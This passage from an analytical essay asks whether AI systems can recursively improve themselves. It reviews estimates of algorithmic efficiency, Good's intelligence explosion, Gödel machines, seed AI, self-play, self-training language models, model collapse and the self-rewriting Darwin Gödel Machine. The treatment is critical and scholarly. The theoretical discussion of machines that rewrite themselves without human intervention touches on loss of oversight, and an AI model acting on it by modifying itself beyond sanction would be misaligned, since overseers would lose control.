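In this equation $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms, no longer for a benchmark, and $k$ is the benefit of more computing. To estimate $k$, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, using three generations of LLaMA. Their estimates averaged 0.168. With $k$ fixed at that value, they found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. That increase has the same effect as multiplying the training compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. On this estimate, efficiency doubles in less than five months.

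The weak point is $k$, which appears in an exponent. The first two LLaMA generations give values of 0.18 and 0.20, and annual gains of fivefold and fourfold respectively. LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a gain of 20-fold. A lower $k$ means that computing helps less, so algorithms must have contributed more to the same progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is from onefold (no progress) to 50-fold a year. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

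### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by trying to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They started with a small transformer, undid individual improvements, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM (a network that processes text one piece at a time) to the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better training data, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

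The missing gains seem to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million weights and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes larger training runs. They extrapolate that the factor would have been about 77 at the scale of training runs in 2017.

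A little algebra shows how the advantage can grow without any further invention. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$ with the old method and $C^{-b}$ with the new one, where $C$ is the training compute and $b$ is larger than $a$. To match a run of the new method, the old one needs computing proportional to $C^{b/a}$. The new method's advantage is therefore

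$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,b/a - 1}$$

For example, if $a$ = 0.08 and $b$ = 0.10, the gain grows with the fourth root of $C$, so the same algorithm gives ten times the gain in a run 10,000 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues identify another change that matters more at large scale. In an influential 2020 analysis, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional computing into larger models, with relatively little extra data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of weights and the amount of data should grow at the same rate, a rule known as "Chinchilla" scaling. Following the older advice wastes little computing in a small run but more as runs grow.

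Switching from LSTMs to transformers trained under the older rule gives an extrapolated 352-fold gain at about 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget for notable models in 2023. Chinchilla scaling contributes another 3.7-fold and everything else about 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on the size of the training run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

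So if the extrapolation is right, most of the gains measured at large scale do not exist at small scale. But the 2023 budget is about a million times larger than the smallest runs in the fits, so small errors in the exponents would change the result considerably. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs behave at large scale, and better tuning might narrow their disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues also had to assume that developers followed the two scaling rules, and their total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. But they measured the widening gap between the two designs directly, without extrapolating.

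The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text and need about half the computing power of ordinary transformers at any scale. If each model in the series has a larger training budget than the last, the advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with an ordinary transformer measures how much today's developers are gaining.

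Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, therefore partly depends on the factors before it in the product at the start of this section. If physical compute stopped growing, some of the growth in algorithmic efficiency would stop too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect.

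They also give a reason not to treat the historical pattern as a law. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing every year. If computing had stayed fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that use less of it at that scale. No one knows how many such methods exist.

### The estimates as doubling times

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That means it halved about 9.5 times in seven years, or about once every nine months.

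They credit the entire fall to algorithms, but time is a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency unless the hardware stays the same. They name neither the hardware nor a source for the figure. If it compares 2019 chips with 2026 chips, some of the gain came from better chips. At 1.41-fold a year, performance per chip would have risen about 11-fold over the period. Assuming the same number of chips and the same utilisation, that would leave a 63-fold gain for algorithms, a doubling every 14 months.

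| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | Prediction error, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Prediction error, runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP | About 1.3× | About 2.5 years |
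| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6× (1–50×) | Under 5 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to GPT-2's prediction error, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | 9 months, if hardware is excluded |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate measures. Prediction error mostly reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Benchmark scores also reflect later training, including the training that teaches "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but it requires much more computing every time someone uses the model. An estimate based only on training compute includes that benefit but omits the extra computing during use.

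Another reason is that Ho and colleagues count better training data as algorithmic progress, while Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and left it out of their 3,360-fold total. This could matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better data might also help explain the GPT-2 figure. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues found had come before 2019, and even a 63-fold improvement since then is more than their remaining factors would suggest.

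For pretraining at large scale, a gain of two- to threefold a year seems the best-supported range. The sixfold estimate may be right for the whole process of building a model, but it is much less certain, and there is little public information about the training compute of models since 2024. Combined with fivefold growth in physical compute, a threefold gain means effective compute grew about 15-fold a year, with algorithms responsible for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share would be about a third with a 2.1-fold gain and slightly more than half with a sixfold gain. These figures assume that the two kinds of growth are separate, which probably overstates the contribution of algorithms.

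### Who found the gains

Better algorithms have produced repeated doublings on a fixed set of chips, as the proposal requires, and at large scale they did so faster than Moore's law. But human researchers did most of this work, including devising the transformer and working out how to divide computing between weights and data. AI systems that find efficiency gains arrived too late to explain most of these gains. Cunningham and colleagues note that when the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering were not conclusively above zero.

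The research also used ever more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. They also cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Algorithms may therefore have improved so quickly partly because researchers had more computing to test them with. Gundlach and colleagues add that an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers who cannot afford a large one may never find out how good it is.

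## What it means for a learning system to improve itself

People found most of the efficiency gains of the past decade. For learning networks to replace better chips as a source of growth in computing power, the networks would have to find such gains themselves. Writers call this self-improvement, but they use the word for several different processes, and evidence that a system can do one of them is often poor evidence that it can do another.

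### Four kinds of getting better

A program that reads handwriting with fewer errors after training has learned a task. Training changed its weights but not the procedure for updating them, which its programmers wrote.

A system learns to learn when practice makes it better at learning. For example, a program that has practised on 50 alphabets might need only five examples of each letter to learn the next one, while an untrained copy would need 500. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that researchers use terms such as "metalearning" both for this and for choosing the algorithm that best suits a problem. Usually, one component of such a system improves another but stays the same.

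A system improves itself when it changes itself or its successor in a way that raises performance. The handwriting program would be improving itself if it tested changes to its own training code and kept the ones that reduced its errors. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection, but this isn't self-improvement because the new code does the same thing as the old.

In recursive self-improvement, each improved system is also better at producing the next improvement. If the handwriting program had to try 100 changes to find one that cut its errors by a tenth, its successor should find another of the same size in fewer than 100 tries. Yampolskiy's version is more demanding, since he expects the gains to grow over time without diminishing returns. On his account, a system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory to qualify, because merely buying more memory makes it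 no better at improving itself. In 2015 he called recursive self-improvement "a purely theoretical concept" and knew of no working example.

All of these notions require a measure of performance. A program with one job can be judged by its running time or error rate. A general-purpose system may get better at one task and worse at another, in which case people can reasonably disagree about whether the new version is an improvement.

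### What a system can change

The things that a learning system can change fall into a rough order, from changes inside one trained network to changes that replace it.

| What changes | Example | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Training adjusts a network's weights | The data, the learning rule and the design |
| Training data | A model writes practice problems and solutions for itself | The rule that turns data into weights |
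| Learning rule | A program searches for a better formula for adjusting weights | The network's design |
| Architecture | A program picks the number and type of layers | The search procedure |
| Code around the model | A model rewrites the program that builds its prompts, checks its answers and stores its notes | The weights |
| Successor | A model writes the training code and tests for the next model | The hardware and the goal |

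The table is not ordered by the size or difficulty of the changes. Code around a model is near the bottom, but a model can edit it in minutes and test the result the same day. A new learning rule or architecture can usually be tested only in a new training run, so each trial is slower and costs more.

Extra computing often improves results, but it is not on the list. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Google DeepMind researcher Sunehag (2026) separates extra computing from improvement in the system itself, using a formal account of how much work a system needs to reach a given level of performance. A chess program that searches for longer before each move may play better without having changed. If developers train a network on the results of such searches, the system does change, and the network can play strongly without searching. Sunehag calls success through heavy computation "grind", and the performance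 a system can reach at each level of work its "grasp".

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known argument for recursive self-improvement is about machines that design their successors. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

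The argument is missing a premise. If people managed to build a machine that designs better than they do, it could presumably build its equal, but it might not be able to build something better than itself. J. Storrs Hall points out in *Self-Improving AI: An Analysis* (2007) that an intellect that can create another at its own level isn't necessarily capable of unbounded self-improvement. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap by explicitly assuming that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation, the "proportionality thesis". With that assumption, a long enough series of small steps leads to a vastly more capable machine. But whether the assumption holds depends on how hard design becomes as machines improve, which is an empirical question that Good's definition can't settle.

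Good also thought that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. Aimone took a similar view half a century later.

### The Gödel machine

Good did not say how a machine should decide which changes to make. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that a machine may rewrite any part of its program, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime, and the calculation accounts for the computing resources the machine uses.

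The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part works on the task, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and whatever is known about the environment. It tries out pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until it derives a theorem of this form:

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{keep the current program at time } t_1)$$

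The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. If enough time is left, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

Keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the rule covers every better rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting for one of those were worth more than switching now, the theorem would be false, and a machine with consistent axioms could not prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher.

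Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so a machine may be unable to prove that some useful rewrites would help. Schmidhuber accepts this limit. He also accepts the more practical limit that a real machine may run out of time or memory before it finds a proof that exists.

The search can also be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among short proof-generating programs according to their prior probability. If a program has $l$ instructions drawn from a set of $K$, that probability can be as low as $K^{-l}$, and the search can take about $K^l$ times as long as running the right program alone. With 16 possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, the factor is 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴. A proof that takes one second to generate could take far longer than the age of the universe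 to find. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, so the method still counts as optimal in the usual theoretical sense, which ignores constant factors. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but only after the initial searcher had found a proof.

For learning systems, the environment is probably a bigger obstacle than logic. Whether a new architecture will recognise next year's photographs more accurately depends on the photographs. The axioms can describe an uncertain environment as a draw from a set of possible ones, but someone still has to choose the set, and the proof is only as good as that choice. Researchers normally train the old and new versions and compare them. Schmidhuber argued that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong as a description of engineering. Developers adopted the transformer because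 it did well in tests, without a proof that it would.

Some changes are easy to prove worthwhile, such as Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If making the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the machine can prove this without calculating the utility of either making or skipping it. Such changes produce the same results in less time, so they are easy to verify but limited in what they can achieve.

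Even a proved improvement need not be recursive. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever forever, and a machine that can easily prove it should abandon a long preparatory calculation and start pressing. Such a rewrite could also delete the proof searcher. The machine would still be following the rule and would earn more reward, but it would never improve itself again.

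### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who coined the term "seed AI", required understanding instead of proof. In *Re: AI* (1999), a message to a mailing list, he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either reaches the limit of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology. The LessWrong wiki entry *Seed AI* adds that the rewriting happens without human intervention and would probably start from minimal intelligence.

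This picture fits a conventional program better than a neural network. The code that defines a network and its training is short, and a capable language model can read and edit it. But most of what the network can do comes from its weights, which no programmer wrote and nobody can yet read like a program. Better training code improves nothing until it is used in a training run. A neural network that followed Yudkowsky's recipe would therefore mostly be building successors, and his definition leaves out the time and chips this requires.

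His first stopping point matters for computing power because a seed AI that could not yet make new machines could raise utilisation and effective compute, but not the peak throughput of the chips it ran on.

### Recursive gain

None of these accounts gives a test that an observer could apply to a particular system. Sunehag's criterion comes closer, because it treats producing a better system as a task in its own right and compares how efficiently two generations perform it.

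Call the producer $r_t$ and its successor $r_{t+1}$. The improvement task $\tau^{\Delta}$ scores every new system relative to the system that actually produced it, and the score is the gain level $q$. The least work $w$ is the smallest amount of counted work with which a system can reach that level, given instructions or hints no longer than $\lambda$. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

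1. The producer helps to make its successor. Replacing some component already present in $r_t$ has to change how $r_{t+1}$ comes about. A component that is merely copied across does not count.
2. On the same improvement task, the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same resources.

The first way of meeting the second condition is that, for some gain level $q$ and input bound $\lambda$ at which both amounts are finite,

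$$w_{r_{t+1}}^{\tau^{\Delta},q}(\lambda) < w_{r_t}^{\tau^{\Delta},q}(\lambda)$$

The second is that, with the same input bound and work budget, the successor can reach a higher gain level than the producer can. Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement is that every generation in a chain has positive recursive gain, with the same evaluator, system boundary and rule for counting work throughout.

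Scoring each system against its producer avoids mistaking a better starting point for a better ability to improve. A program with a 6% error rate will probably reach 5% with less work than one that starts at 20%, simply because it starts closer, but it may not be able to halve its own errors with as little work as its producer could. The evaluator still determines which gains count as comparable. Cutting errors from 20% to 10% and then from 10% to 5% is two equal gains if the evaluator uses ratios, but a large gain followed by a smaller one if it uses percentage points.

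The criterion is also hard to verify. One successful run is enough to show that the successor can do the job with a certain amount of work. To show that the producer needed more, one has to rule out every way it could have done the job with that amount or less. Sunehag can do this for a small constructed example, in which a search program builds an index that reduces the work needed for its next searches. For a large neural network, comparing typical amounts of work is probably the best anyone can do.

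Gains of this kind can't continue forever at one level. If an improvement initially takes 1,000 steps and each round saves at least one step, at most 999 successive rounds can produce savings. After that, any further recursive gain has to involve larger improvements or different conditions.

### Five cases

A game program that trains against itself produces its own training data. As its weights improve, it plays better, and its training data improves too, because a strong opponent exploits mistakes that a weak one would miss. Suppose each gain means winning 60% of games against the previous version. The second gain may well take fewer training games than the first, because a game between two players who move at random teaches little. Later gains will probably take more games as fewer mistakes remain. So the program may show recursive gain for only a few rounds, and its learning rule and architecture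 remain as people wrote them.

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a chip can run, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions faster. Since it is itself a program, it can compile its own source code, which makes it run faster but doesn't give it new ways to optimise. Yampolskiy gives a hypothetical speed gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, with the gains from further passes converging on zero.

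The compiler can pass Sunehag's test of recursive improvement for a while, although one would expect it to fail any such test. Suppose that it can produce a successor only by compiling itself, which takes the original 1.2 million steps and the faster version a million. If the gain level is "at least 3% faster than the producer", both versions reach it and the second does so in fewer steps. The condition therefore holds, even though the actual gain has shrunk from 20% to 3%. The successor would fail at a gain level of 20%, but the definition requires only that some common level exists, so improvement can fade away and still count as recursive. Yampolskiy's definition requires growing gains, which excludes the compiler from the start.

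A dictation program might keep learning after release by adjusting its weights whenever a user corrects it. It gets better at recognizing its users' vocabulary, largely because they supply the corrections, but the rule that turns those corrections into new weights doesn't change. The program gets better at learning only if what it has already learned makes new material easier to learn, as when knowing the vocabulary of one branch of medicine helps with the next. New corrections can also overwrite what it learned earlier.

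Reusing earlier work can save a lot of computation without any such rise. In one of Sunehag's examples, a machine has to report whether a growing string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Starting over each time takes $n + 1$ steps for a string of $n$ bits. A machine that remembers its last answer and its place in the string needs only two steps each time. Over 100 strings, that is 200 steps instead of 5,150. But the number of steps never falls below two, so the machine benefits from its earlier work without getting better at using it.

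A model trained on its own outputs typically generates many solutions to a problem, and a checking program keeps the correct ones for training. This training improves the chance that each attempt is correct. If that chance is 10%, the model needs 44 independent attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. If training raises it to 40%, the model needs only ten. Without some outside test, the model would train on its wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

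The model now needs less compute to produce correct solutions, and those solutions are used in the next round of training, so each improvement could well help produce the next. But the model has less left to learn from problems it already solves, and the next gain depends on harder problems, where its success rate may still be close to zero. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to compare both generations at the same level of reliability.

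In the last case, a laboratory's model writes the code that trains its successor. Both the code and the successor may improve, and a better successor may write better code. Yampolskiy calls improvement by a mixed team of people and AI "indirect", and he wouldn't call it self-improvement while the scientists stay the same.

Sunehag would include the researchers in the system and count their work separately from the machines'. Suppose that one improvement takes 1,000 researcher-hours and a million chip-hours, and that with the new model a comparable one takes 400 researcher-hours and 1.6 million chip-hours. The laboratory can supply 100 researcher-hours and 200,000 chip-hours a day. If the two kinds of work fully overlap, the slower one sets the pace:

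| | Researchers | Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| New model | 4 days | 8 days | 8 days |

Progress speeds up, so the laboratory achieves recursive gain as measured by human work. It achieves none as measured by machine work, because each improvement now takes 60% more computing. Machine work is at least as relevant as human work to a proposal about computing power.

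### Where the "self" ends

Whether the laboratory counts as improving itself also depends on what belongs to the system. This boundary is unclear even for a language model. A prompt is outside help if the system is only the model's weights, but not if the system also includes the program that writes the prompts. Ordinary training raises the same problem, because a network is already changing itself if its training program counts as part of it.

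Yampolskiy asks what "self" would refer to in a system that kept improving recursively, since such a system might replace most of its source code in each generation. To avoid this problem, he suggests speaking of recursive source-code improvement, in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This description fits neural networks well enough, because they mostly improve through successors.

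At the other extreme, the self could be a whole company. In *Fund UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a company, UberTool Corp, that spends millions on a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own tool developers more productive. The company improves itself, though perhaps no single tool does.

If the system is a single program, self-improvement is a strong claim, because the program has to get better without researchers, new data or extra chips, or we have to subtract what they contributed. A program that did this would be good evidence that the process could continue without people. The claim is much easier to satisfy if the system is a whole company. Toolmakers have long used their tools to make better tools, and Aimone's loop between neuroscience and computing would also qualify, although human scientists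 do most of the improving in it.

The wide boundary is legitimate, and it may be the better one for predicting how fast AI will progress. But the company's payroll and data centres then count as part of the effort. If a company doubles its staff and its computing and finds improvements twice as often, each improvement takes as much labour and computing as before, and there is no recursive gain. Leading AI companies have been adding staff quickly, so faster progress alone is little evidence of such a gain. Sunehag would also allow the system to include outside firms that prepare training tasks and programmers whose public code ends up in the training data. A laboratory that seems to be improving itself may depend partly on their work.

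An argument about self-improvement goes wrong when it changes what counts as the system partway through. For example, if a company with thousands of employees and an AI model is speeding up, it doesn't follow that the model could keep going by itself, because the employees are also part of the system that is speeding up.

The proposal about chips has the same ambiguity. If chip design and manufacture are outside the system, learning networks can make better use of the hardware they have, up to Yudkowsky's first stopping point. If design and manufacture are part of the system, better chips are among its own improvements, but then learning networks are one way of making better chips rather than a replacement for them as the source of growth.

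## Programs that retrain or rewrite themselves

Some programs already improve themselves, at least in a limited sense. Some play games against themselves, some language models train on their own answers, and some coding agents (language models equipped with programming tools) edit their own code. Many have improved a great deal, but the total gain matters less to a claim about sustained growth than how the gain changes from round to round. A program passes Sunehag's test for recursive gain only if later rounds use fewer resources or are more productive than earlier ones.

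### Self-play in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, started from random weights and trained on no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. A network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, $p$, and a forecast of the result, $v$.
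2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations with the network's guidance. This search yields better move probabilities, $\pi$.
3. The program plays the game to the end and records the result $z$ as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The network gradually learns to suggest the moves it previously needed a search to find, and the next search starts from those better suggestions.

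The loop needs no human examples because the rules of Go determine who won. A human teacher's advice would become less useful once the program played better than the teacher, but the result of a game is equally reliable at any level of play. Playing an equal opponent also keeps the results informative. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits.

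AlphaGo Zero's progress still slowed during its longest run, which took 40 days and 29 million games. DeepMind reported that it had passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by day 3 and caught up with the stronger AlphaGo Master on day 21. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Master was rated 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero finished at 5,185. So AlphaGo Zero gained up to about 1,100 points in the 18 days before it caught up with Master and only about 330 in the 19 days after that.

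AlphaZero, its successor for chess, shogi and Go, followed a similar course in chess. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, and its rating rose only slightly after that. Playing the training games alone took 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs. The programs got much better at their games, but their learning rule, network size and search procedure stayed as people had designed them, and later gains took more training than early ones.

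### Language models trained on their own answers

Unlike games, most tasks for language models have no rules that determine who won, so researchers need another way to check the model's work. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used questions with known answers. A model with 6 billion weights wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained the original model on all the reasoning they had kept, and used the trained model to generate the next round of reasoning.

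The model scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained directly on the answers, and nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On school mathematics problems it scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for the directly trained model. But the researchers increased the number of training steps by 20% each round, which doubled it about every four rounds, and they stopped when scores levelled off.

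Such training works only if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the model's answers are right, and that the checker accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. The share of right answers among those that pass is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)\,b}$$

If $a$ equals $b$, the checker can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the share is still $p$. With $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.1, the checker raises the share from 10% to 50%. On harder problems, where only 1% of answers are right, the same checker raises it to 8%. An imperfect checker is therefore least useful on the problems where the model has the most left to learn. An exact checker, with $b$ = 0, doesn't have this weakness, although the model still has to find some right answers. Even STaR's check was imperfect, because a model guessing among five options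 is right a fifth of the time, whatever its reasoning.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written questions but kept an exact check. One model invents small programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the solutions. In one type of puzzle, the model has to find an input that makes a program produce a given output. Running the program on a proposed input is quick, but finding the right one may take a long search. The model earns no reward for inventing a puzzle it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is one minus its success rate, so a puzzle it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

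This raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score on separate coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. A 14-billion-weight model gained more, while a 3-billion-weight model gained less and levelled off after about 200 training steps. The "zero" in the name means that this stage of training used no human-written puzzles, though the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code.

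Without an exact check, the answers used for training can become less accurate as the puzzles get harder. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues also had a model generate its own mathematics problems, but treated its most common answer to each as correct. Scores rose, but the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues studied more generally how a model's ability to check answers differs from its ability to produce them. They found that models trained with more computing tended to benefit more from their own checking, but that repeated self-improvement levelled off within a few rounds.

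SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), comes closer to a model that learns how to learn. The model writes its own training notes on each new passage, and a short training run on those notes updates its weights. The researchers then test the updated model without the passage and reward the notes that led to good answers. Accuracy on questions about the passages was 33.5% after training on the passages alone, 39.7% with notes the model wrote before any reward training, and 47.0% after two rounds of it. The final result was slightly better than training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. SEAL thus improved the model's ability to produce its own training data, which is one ingredient of recursive improvement. However, further rounds brought diminishing returns, and learning new passages made the model forget earlier ones.

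AI developers now rely heavily on training with automatic checks. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that data from a model's own interactions, in simulations or the real world, might make up for a shortage of good human data. They also think it plausible that AI-made training data is already helping to improve the next generation of models, through "reasoning" models. But much of the checking still depends on people. Sunehag notes that the training-data supplier Scale AI reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring attempts. People therefore contribute their expertise by designing the tasks and the scoring, even when a model generates all the answers.

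### Degradation from generated data

A model that trains on its own output without any check may get worse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense.

A simple example shows why. Estimate the mean and variance of a bell curve from $M$ samples, draw $M$ new samples from the estimated curve, and repeat. With the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance after $n$ generations is

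$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{n}\sigma_0^2$$

When each generation of a model is trained on 100 samples from the previous one, about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations. A sample tends to miss rare values, and a model trained on it cannot recover them.

This result depends on discarding the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each generation's training set, performance degraded only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each time with adding the generated data to what was already there. For linear regression, they could calculate the difference. Replacement adds the same amount of error in every generation, so the error after ten generations is ten times the original. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ contributes only $1/i^2$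 as much, because its errors are diluted by all the earlier data. The total can then never exceed

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{i^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the original error. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

The reply convincingly answers the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it doesn't show how a model could improve. In the regression example, the error never falls below its original level. The training set also becomes ten times as large after ten generations, so a model that trains on all of it needs about ten times the computation to avoid getting much worse. To get better, a model needs new information from outside its own output, such as the result of a game, the result of running a program, or new human examples.

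### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that supplies tools, builds prompts and manages attempts. It can test changes to its own code on programming tasks. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such agents rewrite their scaffolds. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof, but their system uses a benchmark test instead. It also keeps a growing archive of agents rather than a single current version.

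The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each of the 80 iterations then had the same steps:

1. **Selection.** The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
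3. **Mutation.** The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. **Testing.** The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it moves on to more tasks and joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

For an agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, the selection probability is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

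An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27. The system is therefore more likely to choose the lower-scoring agent. This helped on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems it attempted, up from 20% for the first agent. On a 50-task subset of Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On all 225 Polyglot tasks, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full-benchmark result is probably a better measure because the system had used the subset to choose among agents. Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might make, such as viewing a file by line numbers, replacing part of a file instead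 of all of it, and making several attempts and asking a model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
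| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

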